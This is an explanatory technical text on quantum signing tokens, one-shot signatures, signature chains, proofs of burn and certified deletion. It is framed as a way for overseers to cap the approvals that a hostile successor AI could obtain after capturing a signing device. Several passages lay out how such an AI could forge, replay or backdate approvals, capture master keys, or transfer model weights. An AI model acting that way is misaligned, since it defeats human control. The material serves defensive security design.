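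## Quantum signing tokens

A good laboratory might extract the key from a stolen signing chip. With the signing tokens that Ben-David and Sattath designed, the overseer holds a quantum state instead of a key. She signs a message by measuring the state, which destroys it, so a used token cannot sign again. A thief who takes an unused token can sign one message.

### From quantum money to signatures

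The scheme grew out of research on banknotes that nobody can copy, the first kind of which Stephen Wiesner described around 1970. Each note had a serial number and a row of $n$ qubits, each in one of the states $|0\rangle$, $|1\rangle$, $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$, and the bank kept a list of those states. A forger without the list could copy a note with probability at most $(3/4)^n$. But only the bank could check a note, and a forger who could submit notes for checking and get them back could easily break Wiesner's scheme.

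Aaronson and Christiano's *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (2012) describes quantum banknotes that anyone can check. The bank picks a secret set of bit strings and puts a note's qubits into a superposition of all of them. It also publishes a test for whether a string belongs to the set, and this test must not reveal the set. Ben-David and Sattath use the same quantum state as a signing token.

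The secret set is a subspace. To add two strings, add them bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. A set of strings is a subspace if the sum of any two members is also a member. The issuer picks a random subspace $A$ of the $n$-bit strings with dimension $n/2$, which means that it has $2^{n/2}$ members. Its dual,

$$A^\perp = \{\, b : a_1b_1 + \dots + a_nb_n = 0 \bmod 2 \ \text{ for every } a \in A \,\},$$

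contains every string that shares an even number of 1s with each member of $A$. The dual also has $2^{n/2}$ members. The token is the equal superposition

$$|A\rangle = \frac{1}{2^{n/4}} \sum_{a \in A} |a\rangle.$$

To sign a 0, the overseer measures the qubits directly and gets a random member of $A$. To sign a 1, she first applies the Hadamard operation to every qubit, which turns $|A\rangle$ into $|A^\perp\rangle$, and then measures to get a random member of $A^\perp$. The string she gets is her signature.

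### A token of four qubits

Suppose that $n = 4$ and the issuer picks

$$A = \{0000,\ 1010,\ 0111,\ 1101\}.$$

Adding 1010 and 0111 gives 1101, and the other sums stay in the set too. The dual is

$$A^\perp = \{0000,\ 1110,\ 0101,\ 1011\}.$$

For example, 1110 shares two 1s with each of 1010, 0111 and 1101. The token is

$$|A\rangle = \tfrac12\big(|0000\rangle + |1010\rangle + |0111\rangle + |1101\rangle\big).$$

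The Hadamard operation on all four qubits turns a single string $a$ into a superposition of all sixteen strings $b$. Each has amplitude $\tfrac14$ if $a$ and $b$ share an even number of 1s and $-\tfrac14$ if they share an odd number. For the whole token, the amplitude of $b$ is therefore

$$\tfrac18 \sum_{a \in A} (-1)^{a \cdot b},$$

where $a \cdot b$ counts the shared 1s. If $b$ is 1110, all four terms are $+1$ and the amplitude is $\tfrac12$. If $b$ is 1000, the terms are $+1, -1, +1, -1$ and cancel out. The same happens for every other string outside the dual, which leaves

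$$\tfrac12\big(|0000\rangle + |1110\rangle + |0101\rangle + |1011\rangle\big) = |A^\perp\rangle.$$

When the overseer signs a 0, she gets one of the four members of $A$, each with probability 1/4. Three of them are valid signatures. The fourth, 0000, belongs to every subspace, so anyone could write it down without a token, and the verifier must reject it. Signing therefore fails with probability 1/4, and a failed attempt still uses up the token.

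If she gets 1010, the qubits are left in the state $|1010\rangle$, which no longer includes the other three strings. A thief who then applies the Hadamard operation and measures is equally likely to get any of the sixteen strings. Only three of them (1110, 0101 and 1011) are valid signatures on a 1, so the thief succeeds with probability 3/16.

For a token of $n$ qubits, the two probabilities are

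$$P(\text{failed signature}) = \frac{1}{2^{n/2}}, \qquad P(\text{second signature}) = \frac{2^{n/2} - 1}{2^n} \approx \frac{1}{2^{n/2}}.$$

With 64 qubits, each is about one in four billion.

A cleverer thief would ignore the used qubits and guess. Every member of the dual shares an even number of 1s with 1010, so its first and third bits must be equal. Seven non-zero strings meet this condition and three of them are valid, which raises the thief's chance to 3/7. For large $n$, the chance is still tiny after this trick doubles it.

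### Signing a whole approval

A token for a real approval contains many of these states, each with its own secret subspace. For a 256-bit digest, the overseer uses 256 of them, one for each bit. Two different digests differ in at least one bit, so to sign both, a holder would have to get a member of $A$ and a member of $A^\perp$ from the same state.

The token has the same layout as Lamport's one-time signatures. Someone who steals a Lamport key gets both secrets for every bit, but the holder of a quantum state can extract only one of the two kinds of string. A one-time memory sets the same limit but needs a chip to enforce it, while the token relies on quantum mechanics.

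The verifier also needs to know which subspaces to test for. The issuer provides this information in a certificate, as in the scheme with twelve monthly keys. For each token, the issuer picks new subspaces, lists the public keys that test for them in a certificate, and signs the certificate with a master key from an ordinary signature scheme that resists quantum computers. Each approval consists of the message, the certificate and 256 strings. One certificate covers all 256 public keys of a token, so the successor can't combine parts of tokens six and seven into a third approval.

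Certificates could also limit what each token may approve, much as one-time programs can. In Ben-David and Sattath's example, a manager and the bank agree that a transfer signed with an accountant's token may not exceed $1,000.

### What the security claim covers

Ben-David and Sattath call a scheme unforgeable if an attacker who has the public key and $k$ tokens cannot produce valid signatures on $k + 1$ different messages, except with negligible probability. The attacker may have a quantum computer but is limited to a feasible amount of computing time. In the example, a successor that takes seven tokens can't approve eight different actions, because doing so would require forging a certificate or using one token twice.

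This definition would still allow two different signatures on the same message. That could matter if a verifier recognised used approvals by their exact bits, because a second signature on "move the weights" would look new. Ben-David and Sattath show that their scheme also prevents this.

A quantum signing token doesn't prevent someone from replaying a signed approval, so the verifier still needs its record of spent approvals. If two sites keep separate records, each approval should also name the site where it is valid. Ben-David and Sattath propose this for quantum money, where the owner of a banknote can sign a kind of cheque, which uses up the banknote. The cheque names one branch of the bank so that the recipient can't cash it at two branches.

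The mathematical core of the security claim concerns a single state and an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers two kinds of question: "Is this string in $A$?" and "Is this string in $A^\perp$?" The attacker may even ask about many strings at once in superposition. Ben-David and Sattath prove that an attacker with one copy of $|A\rangle$ who wants to find non-zero members of both sets with probability $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of

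$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\; 2^{n/4}$$

questions.

The proof builds on a method by Aaronson and Christiano. It compares two subspaces, $A$ and $B$, that have half their members in common, so the tokens $|A\rangle$ and $|B\rangle$ have an overlap (inner product) of 1/2. Suppose an attacker could turn any token into a pair of valid signatures 99% of the time. For a random choice of $B$, a pair that is valid for $A$ is also valid for $B$ with probability at most 1/4. The attacker's final states must therefore differ more than the tokens did, with an average overlap of at most 0.45. Quantum operations that don't consult the oracle leave the overlap unchanged, and each question to the oracle reduces it by only a tiny amount on average, so the attacker must ask a huge number of questions.

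The bound can't be much higher, because Grover's quantum search algorithm can find one of the $2^{n/2}$ members of $A^\perp$ among all $2^n$ strings with about $2^{n/4}$ questions. If the overseers want an attacker to need about $2^{128}$ questions, each state must have about 512 qubits. A token of 256 states would then have around 131,000 qubits.

### Letting the verifier check without revealing the subspace

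The oracle exists only in proofs, so a real verifier needs a program that does the same job. If a single trusted machine checks all approvals, it can store a secret key that gives it access to $A$. To be secure, this private version needs only a hash function for which even a quantum computer cannot find two messages with the same digest. But anyone who knows $A$ can compute $A^\perp$ and write down valid signatures on both bits without a token. A successor that captured this verifier could therefore forge approvals, as it could with the shared key in *aiAuthZ*.

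For public checking, the program has to test for membership without revealing $A$. It also has to rely on some limit to the attacker's computing power because, as Aaronson and Christiano point out, a forger with unlimited time could search for something that the public test accepts.

Their own way of hiding $A$ failed. They proposed publishing a list of random polynomials that are zero on every member of $A$, and in a second version they added decoys. Other researchers showed how to recover $A$ from the first version. Christiano himself then broke the second using one genuine banknote. A real polynomial is zero on every string in the note's superposition, while a decoy is zero on only about half of them. A forger can estimate these fractions without destroying the note, then remove the decoys, which leaves the version that was already broken. *Cryptanalysis of Three Quantum Money Schemes*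 (2022) also gives an efficient quantum algorithm for the problem whose difficulty was supposed to make the polynomials safe.

Ben-David and Sattath instead assumed an ideal obfuscator, which would scramble the program so well that having the scrambled version is no more useful than asking the oracle. Nobody knows how to build one for this task. *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Coladangelo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the ideal obfuscator with indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker kind that only makes it infeasible to tell apart two programs of the same size and behaviour. This weaker obfuscation would have to withstand quantum computers, and so far researchers have only candidate constructions.

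To make their proof work, Coladangelo and colleagues also changed the token. The issuer picks two more secret strings, $s$ and $s'$, and shifts both sets by adding $s$ to every member of $A$ and $s'$ to every member of $A^\perp$. The shifted sets are called cosets, and the new token is the coset state

$$|A_{s,s'}\rangle = \frac{1}{2^{n/4}} \sum_{a \in A} (-1)^{a \cdot s'} |a + s\rangle.$$

Measuring it directly gives a member of $A + s$, and measuring it after the Hadamard operation gives a member of $A^\perp + s'$. In the four-bit example, if $s$ is 0001 and $s'$ is 1000, the valid signatures are

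$$A + s = \{0001, 1011, 0110, 1100\}, \qquad A^\perp + s' = \{1000, 0110, 1101, 0011\}.$$

The verifier now accepts every member of the appropriate coset, so the overseer no longer loses a token by measuring all zeros.

The shift closes a gap in the proof. The proof replaces the program that tests for $A$ with one that tests for a larger subspace $B$ containing $A$, and does the same for $A^\perp$ with a larger subspace $C$. An attacker can't detect either change. The proof then has to show that even an attacker who knows $B$ and $C$ can't sign both bits. Without the shift, such an attacker can. In the four-bit example, $B$ might be the eight strings that share an even number of 1s with 1110. An attacker who knows $B$ can work out 1110, which is a valid signature on a 1, and can use $C$ to find a signature on a 0 in the same way.

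With cosets, the replacement program tests for $B + s$. Adding any member of $B$ to $s$ gives the same set, so the program doesn't reveal which $s$ the issuer chose. An attacker who knows both of the larger sets still can't find a member of each coset. The gap in the original argument doesn't lead to an attack on unshifted tokens. Ben-David and Sattath wrote in 2023 that it was still unclear whether those tokens need the shift.

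### Twelve tokens and a master key

Suppose the overseers issue twelve tokens in January and have measured five by June, when the successor takes over the signing device. The successor can't use those five tokens to approve anything new, because all that remains of each is the signature it produced, which is already in the log. Unlike with ordinary keys, the overseers don't have to trust the device to have erased anything. If the successor erases the verifier's record, it can replay the five old approvals, but it still can't use those tokens to sign new ones.

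The successor can use each of the seven unspent tokens once, for any action that the token's certificate allows. The overseers might at least want to know whether someone has stolen the tokens. Ben-David and Sattath's tokens have a test, taken from quantum money, that leaves them intact, but it requires a full quantum computer next to the token.

*Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) shows how to test a token remotely from an ordinary computer. In the simplest version, the computer picks a random code and sends an obfuscated program that outputs the code only if its input is in $A + s$. The machine holding the token runs the program on the token and sends back the code. Every string in the superposition produces the same code, so reading the code doesn't disturb the token. If the code is correct, a thief elsewhere can't also produce a member of $A^\perp + s'$. For signing tokens,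 the test relies on an even stronger assumption about obfuscation than the tokens of Coladangelo and colleagues. The test also detects only theft, so a successor that has taken over the machine, and therefore still holds the real tokens, can pass every test and use them afterwards.

A bigger danger is that the successor obtains the issuer's master key. It could then certify any number of new tokens, and the verifier would accept them all. Genovese and Stambler make this point in *A Note on Publicly Verifiable Quantum Money with Low Quantum Computational Resources* (2025). They consider such tokens unsuitable for delegating votes, where everyone has to trust that the issuer hasn't handed out the same vote several times.

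The descriptions of the subspaces are also dangerous, because a successor that finds the description of token three can sign new messages under that token's certificate, even though the overseers measured the token months ago. Only the verifier's record of spent certificates would stop these messages.

The overseers would therefore have to destroy the master key and all the descriptions as soon as they have issued the twelve tokens. Copies might survive, as with any erased key, but these secrets need to exist only for the few hours of a supervised ceremony, whereas an ordinary signing device has to store its unused keys all year. The issuer might not need quantum hardware. Ben-David and Sattath mention a variant by Omri Shmueli in which an issuer with only a classical computer creates the token by exchanging messages with the holder's quantum computer.

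If the overseers destroy the master key in January, the last token may have to be stored until December. Signing takes only one layer of Hadamard operations and a measurement, but Ben-David and Sattath considered long-term storage of such states beyond the technology of the time. They thought tokens might become practical sooner where people use them shortly after receiving them. The overseers could issue each token just before using it, but they would then have to protect the master key all year. One-shot signatures would avoid this dilemma because they have no secret master key, as Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*.

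## One-shot signatures

Anyone with a quantum computer can create a one-shot signature key, but even its creator can sign only one message with it. The same limit would apply to a successor that created a key on its own hardware. One-shot signatures don't need the master key or the secret subspace descriptions that an issuer of signing tokens has to destroy.

### The definition

Amos, Georgiou and colleagues (2020), in *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication*, defined these schemes. In the form that later papers use, a scheme has four algorithms:

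- $\text{Setup}(1^\lambda) \to crs$ produces the common reference string, public data that a trusted party generates once and all users rely on.
- $\text{Gen}(crs) \to (pk, |sk\rangle)$ creates a public key, which is an ordinary string, and a quantum signing key.
- $\text{Sign}(crs, |sk\rangle, m) \to \sigma$ uses up the signing key and outputs the signature, another ordinary string.
- $\text{Ver}(crs, pk, m, \sigma)$ outputs 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject".

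Only $\text{Gen}$ and $\text{Sign}$ require a quantum computer. The security parameter $\lambda$ sets how hard attacks should be. With $\lambda = 128$, an attack should take about $2^{128}$ steps.

In the security definition, the attacker receives $crs$ and chooses everything else, including how to create the key. It wins if it outputs one public key with valid signatures on two different messages. The scheme is secure if every efficient quantum attacker has only a negligible chance of finding $pk$, $m_0 \neq m_1$, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ such that

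$$\text{Ver}(crs, pk, m_0, \sigma_0) = \text{Ver}(crs, pk, m_1, \sigma_1) = 1.$$

A stronger version, which *Quantum Fire with Delegated Cloning* (2026) spells out, also rules out two different signatures on the same message.

Not every scheme called a one-shot signature has all these properties. Liu and colleagues use the name for a scheme in which an issuer creates the tokens with a secret key, so a successor that takes control of the issuer can make more.

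### Creating a key that its creator cannot copy

Key generation starts with a hash function $H$ that gives many inputs the same output. The signer prepares a superposition of all inputs, computes $H$ on it, and measures only the hash. She gets a random value $y$, and her qubits now hold a superposition of all the inputs that hash to $y$. If she repeats the procedure, she will almost certainly get a different $y$. If she could make two copies of the state for the same $y$, she could measure both and would probably get two different inputs with the same hash. A secure hash function makes such a pair (a collision) infeasible to find. So $y$ can serve as the public key, and the remaining state as a signing key that nobody can copy.

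An ordinary hash function probably wouldn't work, however. For most of them, researchers expect the superposition to be no more useful than a single input, which anyone can copy. The schemes therefore give each $y$ a hidden coset, a shifted subspace like the ones in the signing tokens of Coladangelo and colleagues. In the construction by Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, the common reference string contains three scrambled programs:

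- $P(x)$ returns the hash $y$ of the input $x$ and a string $u$ from the coset that belongs to $y$.
- $P^{-1}(y, u)$ returns $x$ if $u$ is in that coset, and otherwise rejects.
- $D(y, v)$ tests whether $v$ is in the dual of the subspace behind the coset.

A toy version has sixteen inputs and four possible hashes. The device starts with all sixteen inputs and runs $P$, which gives

$$\tfrac14 \sum_x |x\rangle |y_x\rangle |u_x\rangle.$$

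It then uses $P^{-1}$ to reset the register that holds $x$. If $x$ stayed there, it would act as a record of which $u$ is which and spoil the signing step. Finally, the device measures $y$. Suppose it gets 10, and the coset for 10 is $\{0001, 0110, 1011, 1100\}$. The public key is 10 and the signing key is

$$\tfrac12\big(|0001\rangle + |0110\rangle + |1011\rangle + |1100\rangle\big).$$

### Signing and checking

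A valid signature on a bit is any string in the coset that begins with that bit. Here, 1011 and 1100 are signatures on a 1, and 0001 and 0110 are signatures on a 0.

To sign a 1, the overseer first measures only the first qubit. Half the time she gets 1 and measures the other three qubits to complete her signature. If she gets 0, her qubits hold only 0001 and 0110, and she has to restore the other two strings. She applies the Hadamard operation to every qubit, uses $D$ to test whether the result lies in the dual, and applies the Hadamard operation again. Half the time the test succeeds, and she recovers the original key. If it fails, she still gets all four strings back, but two have minus signs, which don't affect the next measurement. Either way, she measures the first qubit again, with another even chance of getting 1. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

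She can't use this trick to restore the key after measuring the whole string. A single string such as 1011 passes the test with probability 1/4, because the coset has four members. If the coset has $2^{128}$ members, the probability is $2^{-128}$.

Each message must have many valid signatures. If there were only one, the final measurement would have a certain outcome and leave the state undisturbed, so the signer could undo every step and sign again. Amos and colleagues note that quantum mechanics therefore can't replace the one-time memories used in one-time programs, because those memories have to return a fixed secret.

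To check the signature 1011 on the bit 1, the verifier runs $P^{-1}(10, 1011)$ on an ordinary computer. It accepts if the program returns an input and the signature begins with 1. Anyone with both 1011 and 0110 could run $P^{-1}$ on each and get two inputs with the same hash. Signing twice is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision in $H$. The scheme's security depends on whether $H$ resists collisions even when everyone can run $P$, $P^{-1}$ and $D$.

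### A flawed proof and a new construction

Amos and colleagues designed a hash function that divided the $n$-bit strings into non-overlapping cosets. Their proof used an oracle instead of real scrambled programs and argued that an attacker would need about $2^{n/4}$ queries to find a collision. Another researcher later found an error that led to the proof's retraction. The error doesn't reveal an attack, but for several years nobody knew whether one-shot signatures could exist even with an oracle.

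Shmueli and Zhandry doubt that anyone can repair the proof with the same method, which tracks how slowly an attacker learns to tell similar oracles apart. The proof for Ben-David and Sattath's tokens does the same. Such methods give only weak bounds when a short piece of evidence can settle a problem, as it can here, because two inputs with the same hash prove that a collision exists.

Shmueli and Zhandry changed the construction instead. The cosets of Amos and colleagues had to fit together like tiles, so each revealed something about the others. Shmueli and Zhandry pick every coset independently at random, let them overlap, and use a secret random permutation to match inputs to cosets. Their proof first replaces $D$ with a test that accepts many more strings, a change the attacker can't detect. The attacker could work out the new test's answers without access to it, so $D$ no longer helps.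 The attacker's remaining task is at least as hard as finding a collision in a random function that sends two inputs to each output, and earlier work had shown that this is hard for quantum computers.

With an oracle, this proof needs no unproven assumption. Building the scheme without an oracle requires publishing $P$, $P^{-1}$ and $D$ as obfuscated programs, and replacing the random permutation with one that a short program can compute. Nobody had previously proved anything useful about an obfuscated permutation of this kind. Shmueli and Zhandry designed one whose key can secretly include an extra rearrangement of the outputs, so the program can be changed during the proof without the attacker noticing. Their scheme is secure if strong assumptions about obfuscation and learning with errors hold.

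The permutation takes a lot of computation on a quantum computer, so Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, left it out of their streamlined version. They found that without it, somebody who knows a public key can start key generation from that value and produce a second copy of the signing key. Hiding the first step of key generation inside the obfuscated program stops this attack, but an attacker could still run key generation twice on entangled inputs and get two signing keys with the same public key. Muraleedharan and colleagues suggest another hidden step to prevent this, and say that a secure version needs some such protection. Signatures are no longer guaranteed to be one-shot if the creator can choose the public key instead of receiving a random one.

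### Shorter signing keys

A real approval has a digest of many bits, and the first sound scheme signed each bit with separate quantum states. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2026) estimates that this takes on the order of $\lambda^4$ qubits, because the digest has about $\lambda$ bits, signing each bit reliably takes about $\lambda$ states, and each state has about $\lambda^2$ qubits. The paper's own scheme needs about $\lambda^2$ qubits. For $\lambda = 128$, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of qubits from 268 million to about 16,000.

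Huang and Vaikuntanathan removed one factor of $\lambda$ by having the signer look for the message bit in the coset string $u$, as in the toy example, instead of in the hash input $x$. By their account, the earlier scheme required an $x$ that begins with the right bit, but the inputs that share a hash form an irregular set, so the signer needed many states to be sure of success. In a typical coset, exactly half the strings begin with each bit, so Grover's quantum search can steer the state into the correct half every time.

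To remove the other factor, they sign the whole digest with one state. Measuring 128 bits at once until they all match would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. A signer can instead fix the bits one at a time. After each success, she must be able to return to the part of the coset with the right opening bits, so the common reference string needs extra tests for these smaller cosets.

Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory*, found a way to work on all the bits in parallel. The signer measures them together, keeps the half that match, and scrambles and measures the rest again. After three rounds, about seven eighths match. The signer uses an error-correcting code, which spreads the digest over more bits so that any two digests give very different strings. The verifier tolerates errors in up to a sixth of the bits.

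The same paper disputes Huang and Vaikuntanathan's figures. It puts the earlier scheme at $\lambda^3$ qubits with an oracle, because that scheme already signed with coset strings. It also argues that Huang and Vaikuntanathan's proof doesn't justify $\lambda^2$ qubits without an oracle, because the proof covers only attackers that run in much less than $2^\lambda$ time.

| Scheme | Qubits with an oracle | Qubits without an oracle |
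|---|---|---|
| First sound scheme, by Huang and Vaikuntanathan's count | $\lambda^4$ | $\lambda^4$ |
| First sound scheme, by Shmueli and Zhandry's count | $\lambda^3$ | More than $\lambda^3$ |
| Huang and Vaikuntanathan's scheme | $\lambda^2$ | $\lambda^2$ by their count, $\lambda^4$ by Shmueli and Zhandry's |
| Shmueli and Zhandry's later scheme | $\lambda$ | $\lambda^2$, or about $\lambda$ under stronger assumptions |

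Every scheme needs at least about $\lambda$ qubits, because with fewer an attacker could search for the key. *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Huang, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) merges and replaces the two teams' earlier papers.

Huang and Vaikuntanathan's scheme also never fails to sign, whereas the parallel method has a tiny chance of failure. The usual definition only requires signing to work for a message fixed in advance, but *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money* (2026) requires it to work even when an adversary picks the message after seeing the public key. Overseers should want the stronger guarantee if an AI system drafts the actions they approve, because a failed attempt could waste a credential.

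### The secret behind the setup

One-shot signatures have no master key for issuing credentials, but whoever generates the common reference string chooses the short secret key that determines every coset. A successor that found this key could sign any message under any public key, including the five that the overseers have already used.

Amos and colleagues suggest that the generator destroy such a secret after publishing the string. The overseers would need a supervised ceremony for this, as they would for a root key, but only once, because one string can serve any number of credentials for years. Several organisations could share a string and all send witnesses to the ceremony.

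A simpler scheme is possible if only one trusted machine checks approvals. *One-Shot Signatures and Applications* describes a version that relies only on learning with errors, without obfuscation, but requires the verifier to hold a secret trapdoor. A later AI system that took control of this verifier could use the trapdoor to forge approvals.

### Endorsing a one-shot key

Anyone can create a one-shot key, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the overseers approved anything. Amos and colleagues solve this by delegation. The signing device creates a key pair and sends the public key to the overseers, who sign it with an ordinary post-quantum root key and send back that signature as an endorsement. The device can then sign one approval. The verifier receives the action, the one-shot signature, the public key and the endorsement, and checks both signatures.

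Only ordinary messages pass between the device and the overseers, so the overseers don't need a quantum computer. A thief who copies the messages gets nothing useful without the quantum state. The device has to create its key first, because if the overseers sent a string that the device could later turn into a signing key, the device could copy the string and make several keys.

As with signing tokens, the verifier still needs its record of spent approvals to stop replay.

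The root key is the remaining weakness. Amos and colleagues show that a dishonest signer who obtains $k$ endorsements can't produce more than $k$ approvals. But a successor that captures the root key in June can make $k$ as large as it likes by repeatedly creating a new one-shot key, endorsing it, and using it to approve an action. The verifier accepts every approval because each key is endorsed and signs only once.

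### A fixed list of twelve

The overseers can fix this vulnerability by endorsing twelve one-shot public keys in January and then destroying the root key. They could also skip the root key and store the twelve public keys directly in the verifier. A successor that arrives in June can create any number of one-shot keys, but the verifier won't accept them.

This is the same repair as for ordinary keys and signing tokens, except that creating a one-shot key leaves no backup or subspace description for the successor to find. The overseers could even let an untrusted machine create the twelve keys, although that machine could then use each key once.

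As with signing tokens, the overseers still have to guard the signing device and the verifier, and keep some of the quantum states intact until December.

They can at least check that a stored key still works. *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (2026) includes such a test in its definition of the scheme. Amos and colleagues describe one method, in which the holder signs a message without measuring the result, checks that the signature would be valid, and then reverses all the steps. This does not damage a working key. The test would also be useful if the overseers recovered the device after a suspected theft. If key eight still passes, it has almost certainly not been used to sign anything, because otherwise the overseers could now produce a second signature with it.

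### Letting each key endorse the next

A chain of one-shot keys avoids both the root key and the long storage of twelve states. In January the overseers create a single key and store its public half, $pk_1$, in the verifier. When they approve the first action $m_1$, the device creates a second key pair and uses the first signing key to sign

$$(m_1, pk_2).$$

This uses up the first key. The second key signs $(m_2, pk_3)$ for the second approval, and so on. Each approval comes with the whole chain before it, so the verifier can trace it back to $pk_1$.

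Nobody can rewrite a chain, because replacing the third approval with a different one would require signing a second message with the third key. If the successor restored the verifier's record from March, which ends at the second approval, it could replay the third, fourth and fifth approvals but couldn't change them. A trinket's counter gives the same protection, but only as long as nobody extracts the private key from its chip.

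A chain doesn't limit the number of approvals by itself. A successor that takes the device in June holds the sixth key and can use it to endorse a seventh key of its own, and so on indefinitely. The verifier therefore has to count the approvals in the chain and reject any after the twelfth. The successor then gets seven approvals, the same number as with a fixed list.

In the version of the chain that Muraleedharan and colleagues describe, each signer authorises the next with an ordinary reusable key. A successor AI that captures one of these keys could authorise many continuations, unless the verifier has another way to limit them. The overseers should instead have the one-shot key itself endorse the next public key, as Amos and colleagues do.

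A chain can also make storage easier. The device can create a new key every hour and use the old one to endorse it without approving any action, so each quantum state has to last only an hour. Shmueli and Zhandry list shorter storage times among the advantages of one-shot signatures over earlier kinds of uncopyable states. The verifier would count only links that approve an action. Hourly renewal adds 8,760 links a year, and the last approval has to include them all. Amos and colleagues left shortening such chains as an open problem, and Kiayias suggests replacing them with a short proof that the chain is valid.

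Renewal requires the quantum computer to run all year, which gives the successor more chances to reach it. If one state decays before the device can renew it, the chain ends and all remaining approvals are lost. Nobody can keep a backup, since that would require copying the state.

Amos and colleagues also describe a branching version called budget signatures. If the first public key has a budget of twelve, for example, it can pass that budget on to two new keys whose budgets total no more than twelve. Overseers with seven left could put three on one device and four on another, so that a successor that captured only one device wouldn't get all seven. They could also make different actions use different amounts of the budget. If a restart uses one and a transfer of model weights uses five, a budget of seven allows only one transfer and two restarts.

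### Signatures that can only move forward

Ordered signatures add a tag $t$, such as a date, to every link of a chain. The device signs

$$(pk_{\text{next}}, m, t),$$

and the verifier checks that the tags increase. After signing with one tag, the holder can't add a signature with an earlier tag, because that would require a second branch from a key that has already signed.

This prevents backdating without relying on the device to erase old keys, because each ordered signature destroys the key that made it. Amos and colleagues point out that the scheme stays forward-secure even if the attacker obtains all of the signer's earlier stored data, a guarantee classical schemes can't provide.

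However, the protection covers dates only up to the last tag, not up to the moment of capture. Suppose the overseers signed their fifth approval on 20 May and the successor takes the device on 1 June. The successor can still sign an approval dated 21 May, because that date is later than the last one in the chain. The overseers can prevent this by signing a dummy message at the end of each day. Hourly renewals with time tags would also work. A tag shows only the order of signatures, so the holder can sign today with a tag from next year. The verifier needs its own clock to reject approvals dated in the future.

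The scheme can also force the holder to wait. In what Amos and colleagues call delay signatures, each signature must include proof of a long calculation whose steps must run in sequence. A faster processor speeds up the calculation, but adding more computers doesn't. A successor would therefore have to spend time on each of its seven approvals, giving the overseers longer to notice, unless its hardware is much faster than they planned for.

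### Proving that a credential is dead

The overseers may want to get rid of unspent credentials before the successor can reach them. If they erase an ordinary key, they can't prove that no copy exists. With a one-shot key, they can sign a null message, such as "credential eight approves nothing", and publish the signature. Anyone can then verify that the key can no longer sign a different message. Kiayias calls this a proof of burn.

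The null signature shows that there is no hidden approval signed with key eight, and that the key cannot sign one in the future. If somebody had secretly signed an approval with it in March and kept that approval, two valid signatures would exist under one public key, which the security definition rules out.

A null signature is equally convincing whether it comes from the overseers or from a device that the successor controls. Suppose an overseer asks a signing device to burn key eight, but the successor has captured the device and uses the key to approve a transfer of weights instead. The successor can't then produce the null signature, so the overseer discovers the theft as soon as she checks the result on a separate computer. That would be too late to save the key, but perhaps in time to stop the transfer.

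With twelve separate keys, the overseers would burn the seven unspent credentials by signing seven null messages. With budget signatures, they would have to burn the key at the end of every unused branch. An ordered chain needs only one null message, with the tag $t = \infty$, because no later tag exists. The finished chain also lists everything the overseers approved that year.

Burning works only while the overseers, or a device they still control, hold the keys. If they suspect a takeover in early June and burn all seven credentials that day, a successor that arrives the next day can't use them. If it arrives first, it can use the keys or refuse to burn them, and the overseers can conclude from a missing null signature only that the key may still be usable. They could reduce this risk by assigning each key to one month and burning it at the end of that month if it is unused, so that unused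 credentials don't accumulate. But burning is permanent, so if the overseers burn all seven over a false alarm in June, they have no approvals left for the rest of the year, including for measures against a real takeover.

Using up a signing key is also less final than melting a device. Signing destroys the quantum state, but other valid signatures still exist as ordinary strings in the coset. Anyone can use $P^{-1}$ to check a guess, so a successor AI with unlimited computing power could eventually find one.

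## Certified deletion and revocable signing keys

The holder of a one-shot key can sign a null message to prove that the key is used up, but one-shot signatures that anyone can check rely on strong assumptions about obfuscation. Certified deletion offers a similar proof with simpler tools. The holder measures a quantum state in a way that destroys the information in it and sends the result to the owner as a certificate. Researchers first did this for encrypted messages and later for signing keys.

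### Deleting an encrypted message

Broadbent and Islam compare deletion to returning a locked safe in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019). A borrower who returns the safe without ever having had the key can't get at its contents, even if he finds the key later. Returning an encrypted file doesn't prove that the borrower no longer has it, because he may have kept a copy. Their scheme therefore encodes part of the encrypted message in qubits.

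Suppose the overseers want to send a single secret bit, 1. They pick four random bits, 1, 0, 1 and 0. They encode the first and last in the standard basis and the middle two in the Hadamard basis:

$$|1\rangle, \quad |+\rangle, \quad |-\rangle, \quad |0\rangle.$$

The overseers add the two standard-basis bits to get the mask, $1 \oplus 0 = 1$, where $\oplus$ adds bits so that $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. They add the mask to the message and send the result, $1 \oplus 1 = 0$, together with the four qubits. The middle two bits, 0 and 1, are check bits. The overseers keep these and the list of bases as the key.

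Someone who gets the key can measure the first and last qubits in the standard basis, recover the mask and read the message. To delete the message, the holder measures all four qubits in the Hadamard basis. The middle two always give 0 and 1, and the outer two give random results, so the certificate might be 1011. The overseers accept it if the middle two bits are 01. The mask existed only in the outer qubits, and the measurement has replaced it with random bits, so someone who gets the key later can't read the message.

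The full scheme masks a longer message with a hash of the mask bits and an extra random string from the key. Because real devices are noisy, it also corrects errors and accepts a certificate if only a small share of its check bits are wrong.

### Reading first and deleting afterwards

A dishonest holder might try to read the mask bits before making the certificate. Without the key, it can't tell which qubits hold them, so it has to measure every qubit in the standard basis. That turns each check qubit into $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$. If the holder then measures the qubit in the Hadamard basis, the chance of getting the original check bit is only

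$$|\langle +|0\rangle|^2 = \tfrac12.$$

With 20 check bits, the chance of getting them all right is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

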